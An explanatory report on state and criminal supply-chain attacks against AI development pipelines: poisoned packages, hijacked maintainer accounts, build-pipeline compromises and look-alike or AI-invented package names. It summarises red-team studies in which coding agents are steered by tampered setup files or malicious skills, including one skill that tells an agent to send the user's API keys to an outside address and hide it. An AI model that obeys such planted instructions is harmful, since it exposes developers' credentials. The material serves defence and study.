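# State and Criminal Attacks on the AI and Software Development Supply Chain

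## What is the AI development pipeline, and what is a supply-chain attack on it?

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component or supplier they trust. The attacker plants malicious code in something people install willingly, such as a free code library, a routine update or an add-on for an AI assistant. The AI development pipeline is the chain of people, programs and services that an AI application depends on, from the first line of code to the finished product, and most of them are outside the organization that builds the application.

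*Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a supply-chain attack more narrowly, as one in which an attacker infiltrates a software vendor's network and alters the product before the vendor sends it to customers. This definition suits commercial software, but much of the code in AI applications has no such vendor, because volunteers write it and publish it for anyone to use. The guide does include the poisoning of open-source code in its list of common techniques.

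Three kinds of actor carry out these attacks. Criminal groups want money. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, a loose group blamed for a series of attacks in 2026, steals credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open an account or service) and profits from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. North Korean groups steal for the state, and Microsoft (2026) says the one it calls Sapphire Sleet is mainly interested in cryptocurrency. Espionage services, such as the one behind the 2020 compromise of the software firm SolarWinds, want long-term, undetected access to chosen organisations. The criminal campaigns of 2026 have made CISA's 2021 assessment out of date. CISA thought then that supply-chain attacks typically took strong technical skill and long commitment, though criminals managed some of the simpler ones.

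### From the laptop to the users

Suppose a five-person firm is building an assistant that answers customers' questions from a product manual. A developer writes a few hundred lines of Python on a laptop, and almost everything else comes from outside the firm.

Most of it arrives as packages, reusable pieces of software that other programs install and build on. The developer downloads them from a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package usually needs other packages, called its dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured 48 open-source projects that organisations use in real AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. For every line of code in the projects themselves, nearly four more come in through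 dependencies. A small assistant would use only a fraction of the 48 projects, but the count for the full set is too low because it omits the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components.

Every package has at least one maintainer, a person with the right to publish new versions, and the developer is in effect trusting every maintainer. In June 2026 attackers added malicious code to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Microsoft found that the code ran during installation, so a machine was exposed even if no application on it ever used the package.

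FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) shows what an attacker finds on such a machine. It describes a credential stealer (malware that searches a machine for credentials and sends them to the attacker) that reached the company's own engineers. The malware looked for server login keys, credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, database passwords, the history of typed commands and cryptocurrency wallets.

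The developer also works with a coding agent, an AI system that writes code, runs commands and installs packages. Developers extend these agents with add-ons. Context files, as *Scanning the Harness* (2026) calls them, supply persistent instructions. A skill holds instructions for a particular task and may include scripts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a separate program through which the agent can, for example, query a database or look up documentation. Of the eleven coding agents that *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined, nine accept skills and eight accept MCP servers.

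Installing an add-on requires a lot of trust in its author. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that a skill affects the agent's behaviour as soon as the agent loads it, and that the agent then acts with the developer's credentials, often without a person approving the step. The paper contrasts this with ordinary packages, which it describes as running only when a program calls them, but the Mastra case shows that ordinary packages can also run without being called.

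Add-ons often run with little separation from the rest of the machine. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an MCP server on the user's own computer runs without isolation unless the agent's maker supplies it, and Anthropic's Claude Code isolates skills only if the user turns the feature on. When a skill includes a script, the model receives the script's output but not its code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) notes that some community registries list skills without requiring a security review. In early 2026, Google observed malicious packages disguised as skills for the agent OpenClaw, whose marketplace has since begun scanning every submission.

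Add-ons have dependencies too. FutureSearch's engineers discovered their infection when an MCP plugin inside Cursor, an AI code editor, automatically pulled in the poisoned package.

When the code is ready, the developer uploads it to a build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software. The pipeline usually installs the packages again, so a poisoned version published an hour ago can enter here even if the developer's laptop is clean. The pipeline also holds some of the most powerful credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus list keys to registries for packages, models and containers, and to the clusters of machines that serve users. One pipeline may hold all of them. The firm trusts the makers of every tool that runs inside the pipeline, including its security scanners.

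The pipeline packs the application into a container image, a bundle of the program and everything it needs to run. Developers usually build on a base image from someone else, such as the chip maker NVIDIA, and that image may build on others. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no single list declares everything in the finished image, and that a change to a popular base image alters every training job and live service built on it. Once the container is running, it needs secrets such as the database password and the cloud keys. LiteLLM, an affected supplier, reports in its *Security Update* (2026) that the stealer's targets included environment variables and cluster tokens, where running services commonly keep such secrets.

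The assistant also needs a model. The firm might download one from Hugging Face, the main public hub for models whose makers release the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). It then trusts whoever uploaded the file with more than the model itself, because loading some model files also runs code. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that executed an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Such code can reach whatever credentials the machine holds.

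For harder questions, the firm pays for commercial models and reaches them through an AI gateway, which is software that routes requests to several models and stores their access keys. This is convenient, but it puts the firm's accounts with every AI provider in one place. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing the AI Agent* that a compromised gateway library places malicious code in the path of every request. For this firm, that would include every customer question sent through the gateway. The customers trust the firm and know nothing about these suppliers.

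### What ordinary software lacks

Apart from the agent, the model and the gateway, the pipeline described so far would look much the same at a web shop. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) attributes the difference to the models, datasets and specialised platforms that an AI system has in addition to its source code. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the AI supply chain into four layers. The data acquisition layer covers the software that collects and cleans datasets, and the model training layer covers the software that turns those datasets into weights. In the inference layer, developers combine a trained model with prompts, documents and tools to make a product. The fourth layer is a substrate of containers, build pipelines and monitoring that the other three share.

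Tampering is harder to detect in a model's weights than in code. An engineer can read a program's source, and can sometimes rebuild the program and compare the result bit for bit with the published copy to reveal tampering. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, and two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so retraining a model and comparing the results can't reveal tampering. A checksum confirms that a file is the one the publisher released, but gives no information about how the publisher, or someone inside the publisher's systems, produced it.

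AI systems also have dependencies that no dependency list records. The firm's assistant finds passages in the manual through an index, which works only with the embedding model (a model that converts text into numbers for comparison) that produced it. If somebody swaps the embedding model, the assistant keeps answering, but its answers get worse. This is harder to notice than a broken dependency in ordinary software, which tends to cause a crash.

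Most of the pipeline, however, is ordinary software. This substrate accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the 48 projects themselves, and for most of the indirect dependencies. Attackers have also concentrated on it. In May 2026, Google reported that attackers had found no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models and were using familiar supply-chain methods on the libraries and connectors around them.

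### Ways in

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish under a trusted name. In the Mastra case, one account had publishing rights across the whole project, and the attackers used it to release new versions of more than 140 packages. Their only change to the main package was an added dependency. Microsoft noticed because somebody had uploaded this version by hand, with no matching change in the public source code, whereas earlier versions had come from the project's build pipeline. Attackers often get such an account by deceiving its owner. They did this to maintainers of the JavaScript packages debug, chalk and axios, according to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*.

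An attacker can use a compromised build pipeline in two ways. The first is to alter what the pipeline produces, as at SolarWinds, where an implant added a backdoor during each build. SLSA, a project that sets standards for software integrity, uses SolarWinds as the model case on its page *Supply chain threats*. The second is to steal the pipeline's credentials and publish without it. Cesarano and Monperrus classify the LiteLLM attack as the first kind, but LiteLLM's own early findings suggest the second, in which attackers stole credentials through a tainted scanner in the pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI. The distinction matters to defenders because software built by a compromised pipeline can carry a valid signature. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier AI case, in which attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, that contained a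 hidden cryptocurrency miner. Developers of other projects then found the miner running in their own applications.

An attacker can publish a look-alike package without breaking into anything. The package has a name close to a popular one, and the attacker relies on someone installing it by mistake. CISA gives the example of twelve malicious Python libraries that researchers found in 2018, including "diango" and "djago", which imitated the web framework Django. The copies did everything the real library did, so developers had little reason for suspicion. Besides misspellings, *AgentGuard* (2026) lists names that reorder the words or substitute a synonym. Coding agents have created another variety, which AWS calls slopsquatting. An AI model recommends a package that does not exist, and an attacker who foresaw the error has already registered the name, so the developer can install the malicious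 package without mistyping anything.

The slowest method is to earn trust and then abuse it. A contributor fixes bugs and answers questions for months or years until the project gives them real authority. The best-known case is XZ Utils, a compression tool. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on its library. AWS has since seen a variant in which attackers create their own useful package and maintain it properly while other projects come to rely on it.

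Attackers combine these methods. The dependency they added to Mastra was a look-alike of the date library dayjs, and they had published a harmless version of the look-alike the day before. Researchers also classify the methods differently. The standard academic taxonomy, by Ladisa and colleagues, has four top-level routes: confusing names, subverting a legitimate package, promoting a new malicious one, and compromising the registry's own infrastructure. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), which applies that taxonomy, counts the takeover of a maintainer's account as an attack on the registry, even though the registry's servers may not be compromised. It classes a malicious AI model as a new malicious package, and the fake OpenClaw skills seem to belong in that category too.

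### Where the term stops

Google's threat report separates "AI as a Tool" from "AI as a Target", and news coverage often confuses the two. One of its examples of AI as a tool is a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a system administration program. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped to find and weaponise the flaw. The attack would have exploited an accidental weakness in legitimate software, so it would not have been a supply-chain attack. A malicious package is a supply-chain attack whether or not an AI model helped to write it, because victims receive it through a channel they trust.

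Copying a model by querying it is not a supply-chain attack either. The technique, called distillation, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Imitating a competitor's model this way requires an account and a very large number of questions. It doesn't change the competitor's software or move the weights off its servers.

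Supply-chain attacks are harder to separate from direct break-ins. An attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password, or who finds an AI server left open to the internet, is attacking that one company directly. Yang and colleagues warn that an open server alone can be enough to lose a model. CISA also distinguishes supply-chain attacks from what it calls trusted relationship attacks, in which the intruder breaks into a less secure partner and uses the partner's existing connection to the target, without tampering with a product. But most supply-chain attacks begin with a direct break-in. Intruders broke into SolarWinds' own network before carrying out a supply-chain attack on its customers. In the same campaign, they also attacked a limited number of other organisations directly.

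## Why attack a shared component instead of individual users?

One successful attack on a popular package can put malicious code into thousands of organisations, most of which the attacker has never heard of. AWS considers this far more efficient for a group that wants money than attacking organisations one at a time. The advantage depends on how many machines run the malicious version and what the attacker can take from them.

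### A formula for reach

Reach is the number of environments in which a malicious component actually runs. An environment can be a developer's laptop, a build server or a company's cloud account. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

reach = environments that depend on the component × share that fetch the malicious version while it is live × share where it runs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200,000 environments depend on a package, directly or indirectly. A malicious version stays on the registry for three hours, and 2% of the environments, or 4,000, fetch it in that time. In half of those, the malicious code sits in a part of the program that nobody uses. It runs in the other half, so the attack's reach is 2,000 environments.

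Suppose also that the attacker spends 60 working days on the operation, mostly on deceiving the maintainer, and that one in four such attempts succeeds. The attacker then reaches 500 environments on average. If the same attacker spent the 60 days on direct attacks, with each attempt taking two days and one in twenty succeeding, they would make 30 attempts and break into an average of 1.5 environments. Attacking the shared component gets the attacker into over 300 times as many environments for the same work.

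Other guesses would give a very different ratio. But the effort of attacking users directly grows with every additional victim, while deceiving a maintainer takes roughly the same effort whether 200 or 200,000 environments depend on the package.

The formula multiplies its factors, so one small factor is enough to spoil the attack. The malicious version of a package with an enormous number of users may still reach almost nobody if the registry removes it after ten minutes.

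### How indirect dependencies concentrate reach

Developers don't choose most of the packages they install. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) covers all of npm up to April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting about 80 other packages, including indirect dependencies, and 40 maintainers.

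The study also measured "package reach", the number of packages that depend on a given package directly or indirectly. This measure doesn't count the environments where the code runs. The average reach was about 230, but for each of the top five packages it was between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20 to 25% of everything on npm at the time. Control over packages was also concentrated, since one maintainer often looks after many of them. Together, 20 maintainer accounts could have affected more than half of npm.

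Those figures are old, and npm has since grown to several million packages. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) provides a newer measurement for PyPI. It uses a snapshot of 718,750 packages from February 2026 to model how better or worse maintenance of one package would affect all the packages that depend on it. About 80% of the total effect came from 730 packages, or 0.1% of PyPI. By the paper's count, 43% of the 730 have a single maintainer, so an attacker targeting one of those packages would have only one person to deceive. The model covers neglect rather than sabotage, so the 80% isn't a forecast of an attack's effect, but malicious code does spread through the same dependencies.

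*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated attacks on npm. For each package, it added up the downloads of everything that depends on that package and would automatically accept a malicious update, then divided the sum by all npm downloads. The average across the 1,000 packages with the most impact was 1.93%. npm served about 12 billion downloads a day in 2024, so 1.93% is about 230 million downloads a day. The simulation ignores time and assumes that a malicious update spreads everywhere the version rules allow. It therefore estimates something close to the first factor in the formula, before anybody has discovered the attack.

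Accidental flaws show the same concentration. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.08 million npm packages from a 2023 snapshot and found that 61% relied on at least one other package. Of roughly 1,500 known vulnerabilities, the 23 most common made up half of all cases. Accidental flaws have much more time to spread than malicious updates, because the median flaw in the study went unfixed for nearly five years, whereas registries often remove a malicious version within hours.

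Attackers don't choose packages by popularity alone. In 2018, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of a package called event-stream to hand over publishing rights. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, 5,466 packages depended on event-stream, and 1,165 other packages had at least as many dependents. A less widely used package with a tired or trusting maintainer may well be a better target than a popular one with a careful maintainer.

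### Why downloads are not victims

Reports of an attack usually give the package's weekly downloads, because the registry publishes them. AWS's *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm* estimates that the 18 packages in the debug and chalk compromise had a combined two billion weekly downloads, or about 24 million every two hours if spread evenly.

The number of victims is far smaller than the number of downloads. A busy build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day for one company. Some of the 18 packages depend on others in the group, so a single installation can add several downloads to the total. The total also includes downloads of all older, harmless versions. Many projects keep a lock file, which records the exact version of each dependency, and install those versions until somebody updates the file. He et al. found a lock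 file in 44% of the GitHub repositories they sampled. A project with a lock file adds to the download count every day, but a malicious version can't get into it unless somebody updates during the attack.

After the debug and chalk compromise, the hosting company Vercel searched its customers' builds and found the malicious code in those of 70 teams. Researchers at the security company Semgrep report in *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* that they saw no downloads of the malicious version for some of the less popular packages.

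Download counts are also a poor guide to which packages matter most to other packages. When Tsakpinis and colleagues ranked PyPI packages by downloads and by their importance in the dependency network, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order.

### When an attack spreads by itself

Compromising one maintainer can also give an attacker access to other maintainers' packages. Some of the machines that run the malicious code belong to other maintainers and may hold the credentials they use to publish their own packages. Malware that steals these credentials can publish infected versions of those packages, which then infect their users.

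Whether this grows depends on what epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulates an infection passing between AI agents, defines it as the average number of others that one infected agent goes on to infect. For packages, it is the average number of further packages that each infected package infects:

R = machines that run an infected package × share that hold a usable publishing credential × clean packages that each credential opens

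Each round of infections is larger than the last if R is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 machines run each infected package before the registry removes it, that one machine in 100 holds a usable credential, and that each credential opens two clean packages. R is then 2, and ten infected packages lead to 20 more, then 40, and 320 in the fifth round. If quicker removal cuts the 100 machines to 45, R drops to 0.9, and the outbreak ends at a total of about 100 packages. Halving the time a malicious version stays up can therefore reduce the damage by much more than half.

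In the simulation, R began between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the AI model, and fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. About 43% of infected agents infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 62% of the spread. A package worm on npm probably spreads in a similar way, because publishing rights there are very unevenly distributed. Most infected machines would not spread the worm, but one maintainer with a hundred packages could restart the outbreak.

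The Shai-Hulud worm met the condition in September 2025. AWS counted over 180 infected packages in the first 24 hours, and the total had passed 500 by the time the CERT Coordination Center published *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The number of infected packages, like the number of downloads, does not measure reach. An early count in Vercel's *Changelog* found only 10 customer projects whose builds depended on packages the worm had infected.

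The spread can also pause and resume, because a stolen credential works until someone revokes it. Datadog, a monitoring company, describes a 2025 campaign that stole more than 3,000 secrets, including npm tokens that attackers could use in later supply-chain attacks.

### The debug and chalk compromise

Many larger packages use two small tools, debug, which prints diagnostic messages, and chalk, which colours terminal text. On 8 September 2025 their maintainer, a well-known developer called Qix, fell for an email that imitated an npm request to reset his two-factor login. The attacker then published malicious versions of 18 packages from his account. AWS judges with medium confidence that the attacker was a North Korean group.

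The malicious code acted in the browsers of people who visited websites built with the packages, and did nothing to servers. Before a visitor approved a cryptocurrency payment, the code replaced the recipient's address with a similar-looking one that belonged to the attacker.

The best measurement of how far it got is in Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025). Wiz, a cloud security company, found that 99% of cloud environments contained at least one of the targeted packages before the attack, so the first factor in the formula was near its maximum. Within about two hours of publication, the malicious code was in at least 10% of environments. Such fast spread suggests that many build pipelines install the newest version of a package without anyone reviewing it first.

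Wiz's 10% counts every environment where at least one file contained the code, whether or not the code ran, so it does not measure the attack's reach. To earn anything, the attacker needed a website to rebuild and publish its pages with the bad version. A visitor then had to load one of those pages, send cryptocurrency from it and overlook the changed address. A company that used the packages only on its servers faced little risk.

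The attacker earned almost nothing. Protos' *Explained* cites the Security Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency security researchers, as saying that the attacker directly stole about five cents' worth of ether. The Defiant quotes the group as adding $20 worth of a barely traded memecoin, a kind of joke currency. Higher figures come from the balance of the attacker's address, which Arkham's *Hacker behind largest NPM compromise in history has stolen $500* (2025) puts at $505 and Protos at just over $900. These balances overstate the theft because strangers had been sending memecoins to the address to get attention. About half of the $900 was ether that arrived the morning after the attack.

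The victims' costs were much larger. Wiz compares the attack to a "denial-of-service" on the industry, because companies everywhere spent countless hours checking that they were safe. The Security Alliance also considered engineers' time the main cost, and added the sales contracts that security vendors would sign because of the story.

### Wide reach brings fast discovery

The attacker had very little time. According to the United Nations University, systems at the security company Aikido flagged the malicious updates within minutes, and the maintainer heard about them within five. Arkham credits the discovery to a developer who noticed a puzzling build failure. Accounts differ on how long the packages stayed up. Protos gives about two and a half hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that npm confirmed the last removals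 four hours after the maintainer acknowledged the compromise. Removal times probably varied by package, since Semgrep says many were gone in under an hour.

Popularity makes this kind of discovery more likely. Suppose that each environment running the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of noticing something odd and reporting it (another invented number). With 100 environments, there is a 99% chance that an hour passes without a report. With 20,000, the chance is about 14%. A single report can end the attack for everyone, because the registry then removes the version. Automated scanning of new releases makes discovery even more likely. AWS says it began responding to the Shai-Hulud worm within seven minutes of the infected packages being published.

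An attacker who seeks wide reach should therefore expect to have only hours to take something valuable. The malicious code in debug and chalk was badly suited to this because it depended on a slow chain of other people's actions. A credential stealer can finish during installation. The Security Alliance thought the industry "got lucky", and that a stealthy backdoor aimed at developers could have lasted long enough to get into cryptocurrency applications. With the same stolen account and packages, the attacker might have taken much more.

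Yield is what the attacker gains, whether money, secrets or lasting access. For money, it is roughly the reach, times the share of environments with something worth taking, times what the attacker can get for it. In the debug and chalk case, that share was close to zero. An attack can also have yield without reach. In late 2025, AWS detected more than 150,000 npm packages published to farm tokens from a scheme that rewards open-source work. Farming tokens this way doesn't require breaking into anyone's machine.

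### When a targeted attack pays better

A thief who knows where the money is has little reason to infect thousands of strangers. Arkham contrasts the $505 with a theft from LuBian, a Bitcoin mining pool with facilities in China and Iran. In 2020 a hacker took 127,426 bitcoin from LuBian, then worth $3.5 billion. The theft had a single victim and no large group of developers who could report it, and Arkham uncovered it only in August 2025.

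The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets what is probably the largest heist ever discovered against a famous blunder and leaves out the targeted attacks that failed, which rarely make the news. A better comparison is between the expected earnings from each method for the same work. In the invented example, 60 days of work reached an expected 500 environments through the shared component, or 1.5 through direct attacks. If an environment reached through the package yields $20 on average, the supply-chain attack earns an expected $10,000. Direct attacks earn more only if the average victim yields more than about $6,700. Most small firms might not yield that much, but a cryptocurrency exchange easily could.

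Attacking a shared component makes sense when valuable data is scattered over many machines, the attacker can't tell which ones, and software can collect it automatically. Cloud keys and publishing tokens are good examples. A shared component can also be the better way into a single well-defended company, if that company installs the same packages as everyone else. A targeted attack works better when most of the value sits with a few victims whom the attacker can name in advance, or when the attacker needs to stay hidden for months, which is hard to do in a package that thousands of people are watching.

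Some attackers compromise a shared component and then choose individual targets among its users. The intruders behind the SolarWinds compromise distributed their backdoor widely but used it at only some of the organisations that received it. Attackers can also choose a package with few users, all of them valuable targets. In the first example, a package with a hundredth of the dependents would reach 20 environments instead of 2,000. The attack would earn just as much if each environment were worth a hundred times more, and far fewer people could notice it.

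## Why are AI tools and AI developers attractive targets?

Attackers compromised several AI tools in 2026, including the AI gateway LiteLLM and the agent framework Mastra. A September case involved MemOS, an open-source framework that gives AI agents a memory. Zanki (2026) reports in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers used both MemOS's Python package and its plugin for the agent OpenClaw to steal developers' secrets.

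AI tools might attract attackers because they keep valuable credentials in one place and people install them with little review. Coding agents might also attract attackers because they choose and install packages themselves and have wide permissions on the machines where they run. A simpler explanation is that attackers go after popular software, and AI tools have become popular.

### Credentials in one place

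An AI gateway holds an organisation's keys for every AI provider it uses, so malicious code inside the gateway can find them easily. A thief could use this access to run up a bill. Google warned in May 2026 that an intruder who controls a company's AI systems could also use the company's own models and tools to find and copy sensitive information, or to map the network for a deeper break-in. Google gave no example of an attacker doing this.

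The trade in stolen AI access is better documented. TeamPCP collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, which covers a threat report Google published in September 2026. The same report describes a criminal server that sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Underground prices for AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. This suggests strong demand, although prices would also rise if AI companies shut down stolen accounts faster.

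Some attackers want computing power. In April 2026, an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start high-performance graphics processors at the victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A GitHub token is an ordinary developer credential, so an attacker can get AI computing power without compromising an AI tool.

In the campaign that included LiteLLM, TeamPCP also compromised the vulnerability scanner Trivy and software from the security company Checkmarx. Neither is an AI gateway, but security scanners often run inside build pipelines, and Google says the group took Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build environments. TeamPCP seems to choose tools with access to credentials. AI gateways fit that description very well, but so do some tools unrelated to AI.

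### Young tools and little review

In its September report, Google attributes some of the large compromises of 2025 and early 2026 to the pace of AI adoption. Companies' rush to use AI models has produced many new open-source components, such as MCP servers. Coding assistants have also sped up development, which Google thinks has "likely" led developers to check outside packages less closely. SiliconANGLE reports that TeamPCP has taken advantage of the number of new components by publishing copies of MCP servers with malicious code added. A developer choosing among several new servers for the same database may not know which is the original.

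Security products have been slow to adapt to the new kinds of file. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill in which the author instructed an agent to send the user's API keys to an outside address. The author called this "maintenance" and advised the agent not to mention it to the user. The file had been active for nearly two months, and no antivirus engine on VirusTotal, Google's malware-analysis service, had detected it. Conventional engines look for known malicious code, and this file was written in plain English.

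But developers don't review ordinary packages very carefully either. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that an obsolete Python package called sklearn gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want scikit-learn. A package whose name swaps two letters of the progress-bar tool tqdm appears in the dependency lists of over 960 projects. Careless installation isn't limited to AI tools, so it can't by itself explain why an attacker would choose one over an older package.

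Frequent releases may matter more. If a malicious version stays available for three hours, a user who updates once a week at a random time has about a 1.8% chance of updating in that period, compared with about 0.03% for a user who updates once a year. If people update fast-changing AI tools more often than tools that rarely change, an attack on a fast-changing tool will reach a larger share of its users before the registry removes the malicious version. This advantage is plausible, but it is an inference, and nobody has shown that attackers choose targets for this reason.

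### Agents that choose their own packages

Slopsquatting is the registration of package names that AI models invent. The term combines "slop", slang for poor AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelled names. The invented names tend to be plausible. For example, react-codeshift merges the names of two real tools, react-codemod and jscodeshift. A security researcher registered it in January 2026 as an experiment, and 張 (2026) reports in *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost Dependencies") that it spread to 237 GitHub repositories within weeks.

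The best recent measurement of how often models invent package names is in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). The study checked every package name in 199,840 Python and JavaScript code samples from five leading 2026 models against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. An earlier study of 16 models found rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open models have caught up, while the best models have hardly improved.

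To exploit the package names that AI models invent, an attacker needs them to be predictable. Some are, since all five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. He also found that at least 23 names the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed, and that somebody registered one of the invented names with malware after his tests. That person may have got the name from a model or thought of it independently.

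Checking that a package exists is a weak safeguard once squatters have registered the names that AI models invent. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by its small models, which run on a developer's own computer, already belonged to low-quality or look-alike packages on PyPI.

#### Testing agents with poisoned instructions

Text written by someone else can also lead agents to install a bad package. In a study published in July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested agents on projects where the attacker had tampered only with the setup files, such as instructions and dependency lists. They gave each agent a routine request to set up a newly copied project and install its dependencies, without mentioning security.

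The study tested three Claude models, three GPT models and Cursor's automatic router, which picks a model for each request. It paired them with four harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's commands and control its permissions, in nine combinations. It ran each combination through twelve scenarios, 10 or 30 times each. A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided the bad package or objected before installing it, because malicious code can run during installation. The table totals the results across all nine combinations for six of the scenarios.

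| What the agent met | Caught before installation | Lowest and highest combination |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 29 and 30 of 30 |
| A plausible respelling, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 2 and 30 of 30 |
| An unfamiliar outside source for packages | 30 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| An untrusted source listed inside a dependency file | 25 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
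| An old version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 for all |
| An error message recommending a package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 for all |

The agents were good at recognising wrong package names but poor at questioning where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suspect training data is the cause. Security advisories are full of misspelled package names, while companies have legitimate reasons to use their own package sources.

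Detection depended on the harness as much as on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted source on the local machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, which pauses before running a command, but in only 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI. When the source was on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot CLI, whose built-in instructions include security guidance. The models could often recognize an attack but didn't do so in time. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all 10 runs, then identified it every time when the user asked for a quick security review.

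These results don't show how often real attackers tamper with setup files or how many agents they have fooled. The packages were harmless stand-ins, most attack types had only one example, and the models were tested as they were in June 2026. There was also no human comparison group. The closest available comparison is a study by Singla and colleagues, cited by Bagmar and Saraf, which found that across 117,062 dependency changes, agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time and people 1.64%. The agents may well be safer than people when package names are obviously misspelled, since a 2016 experiment with look-alike packages recorded over 45,000 installations in two weeks.

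The study also does not test slopsquatting. In a separate check, the researchers left a package's name out of the documentation so that the agent had to infer it from the code. All seven models identified the correct name in every run.

#### Steering agents with a malicious skill

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, May 2026) tested a more active attack, in which the developer has installed a skill that looks like ordinary coding guidance but contains text written to make the agent favour the attacker's package. The researchers used an automated search to find effective wording. Then, on coding tasks the search had not used, they measured how often the model included that package in its code, installation commands or dependency lists.

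The five models were small and open: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Success rates on four sets of tasks ranged from 21% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for the largest Qwen model. A blunt recommendation in the skill, without optimizing its wording, worked between 1.5% and 87.5% of the time.

Models that rarely invent packages can still be easy to steer toward an attacker's package. The two larger Qwen models invented packages at rates below 4% on every set of tasks when given a harmless skill, but adopted the attacker's package in 52 to 100% of cases when given the malicious one. This is probably because they are better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

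The attack depends on a readable package name in the skill, which could help a careful reviewer spot it. When the researchers removed the name or heavily obscured it, the success rate fell to zero. Of the eight automated scanning set-ups they tried, only two flagged the skills as malicious. One gave them a low risk rating and five found nothing.

These percentages count suggestions, not successful break-ins. An attacker would still need a developer to install the malicious skill and then accept the package. Liu and colleagues didn't test closed commercial agents, which may have additional checks. They obtained the main results with the search set to maximise success and ignore stealth.

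#### Signs of real attacks

Attackers have begun trying to exploit the package recommendations that AI models make. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in August 2026 somebody published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind that AI models invent. The packages delivered a data stealer and a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely. 張 describes a campaign linked to North Korea in which the attackers wrote package documentation specifically to win recommendations from AI models. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have also shown that they can run code on a user's machine by registering names that popular assistants invent.

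It is harder to find victims who were demonstrably harmed by an agent's choice of package. Names that look like AI inventions also look like the names of ordinary small tools, so the 800 packages may have been aimed at people too. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes Amazon's description of attackers as "beginning to probe AI-based code systems", and that description seems about right. The best-known compromises of 2026 used real packages under their real names, which an agent or a person would have had good reason to install. Automatic installation still increased their reach. For example, the MCP plugin in FutureSearch's code editor fetched the poisoned LiteLLM package.

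### Wide permissions

In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the coding agent inherited the developer's API keys, cloud credentials and code-repository settings. An attacker who can influence an agent can use them too.

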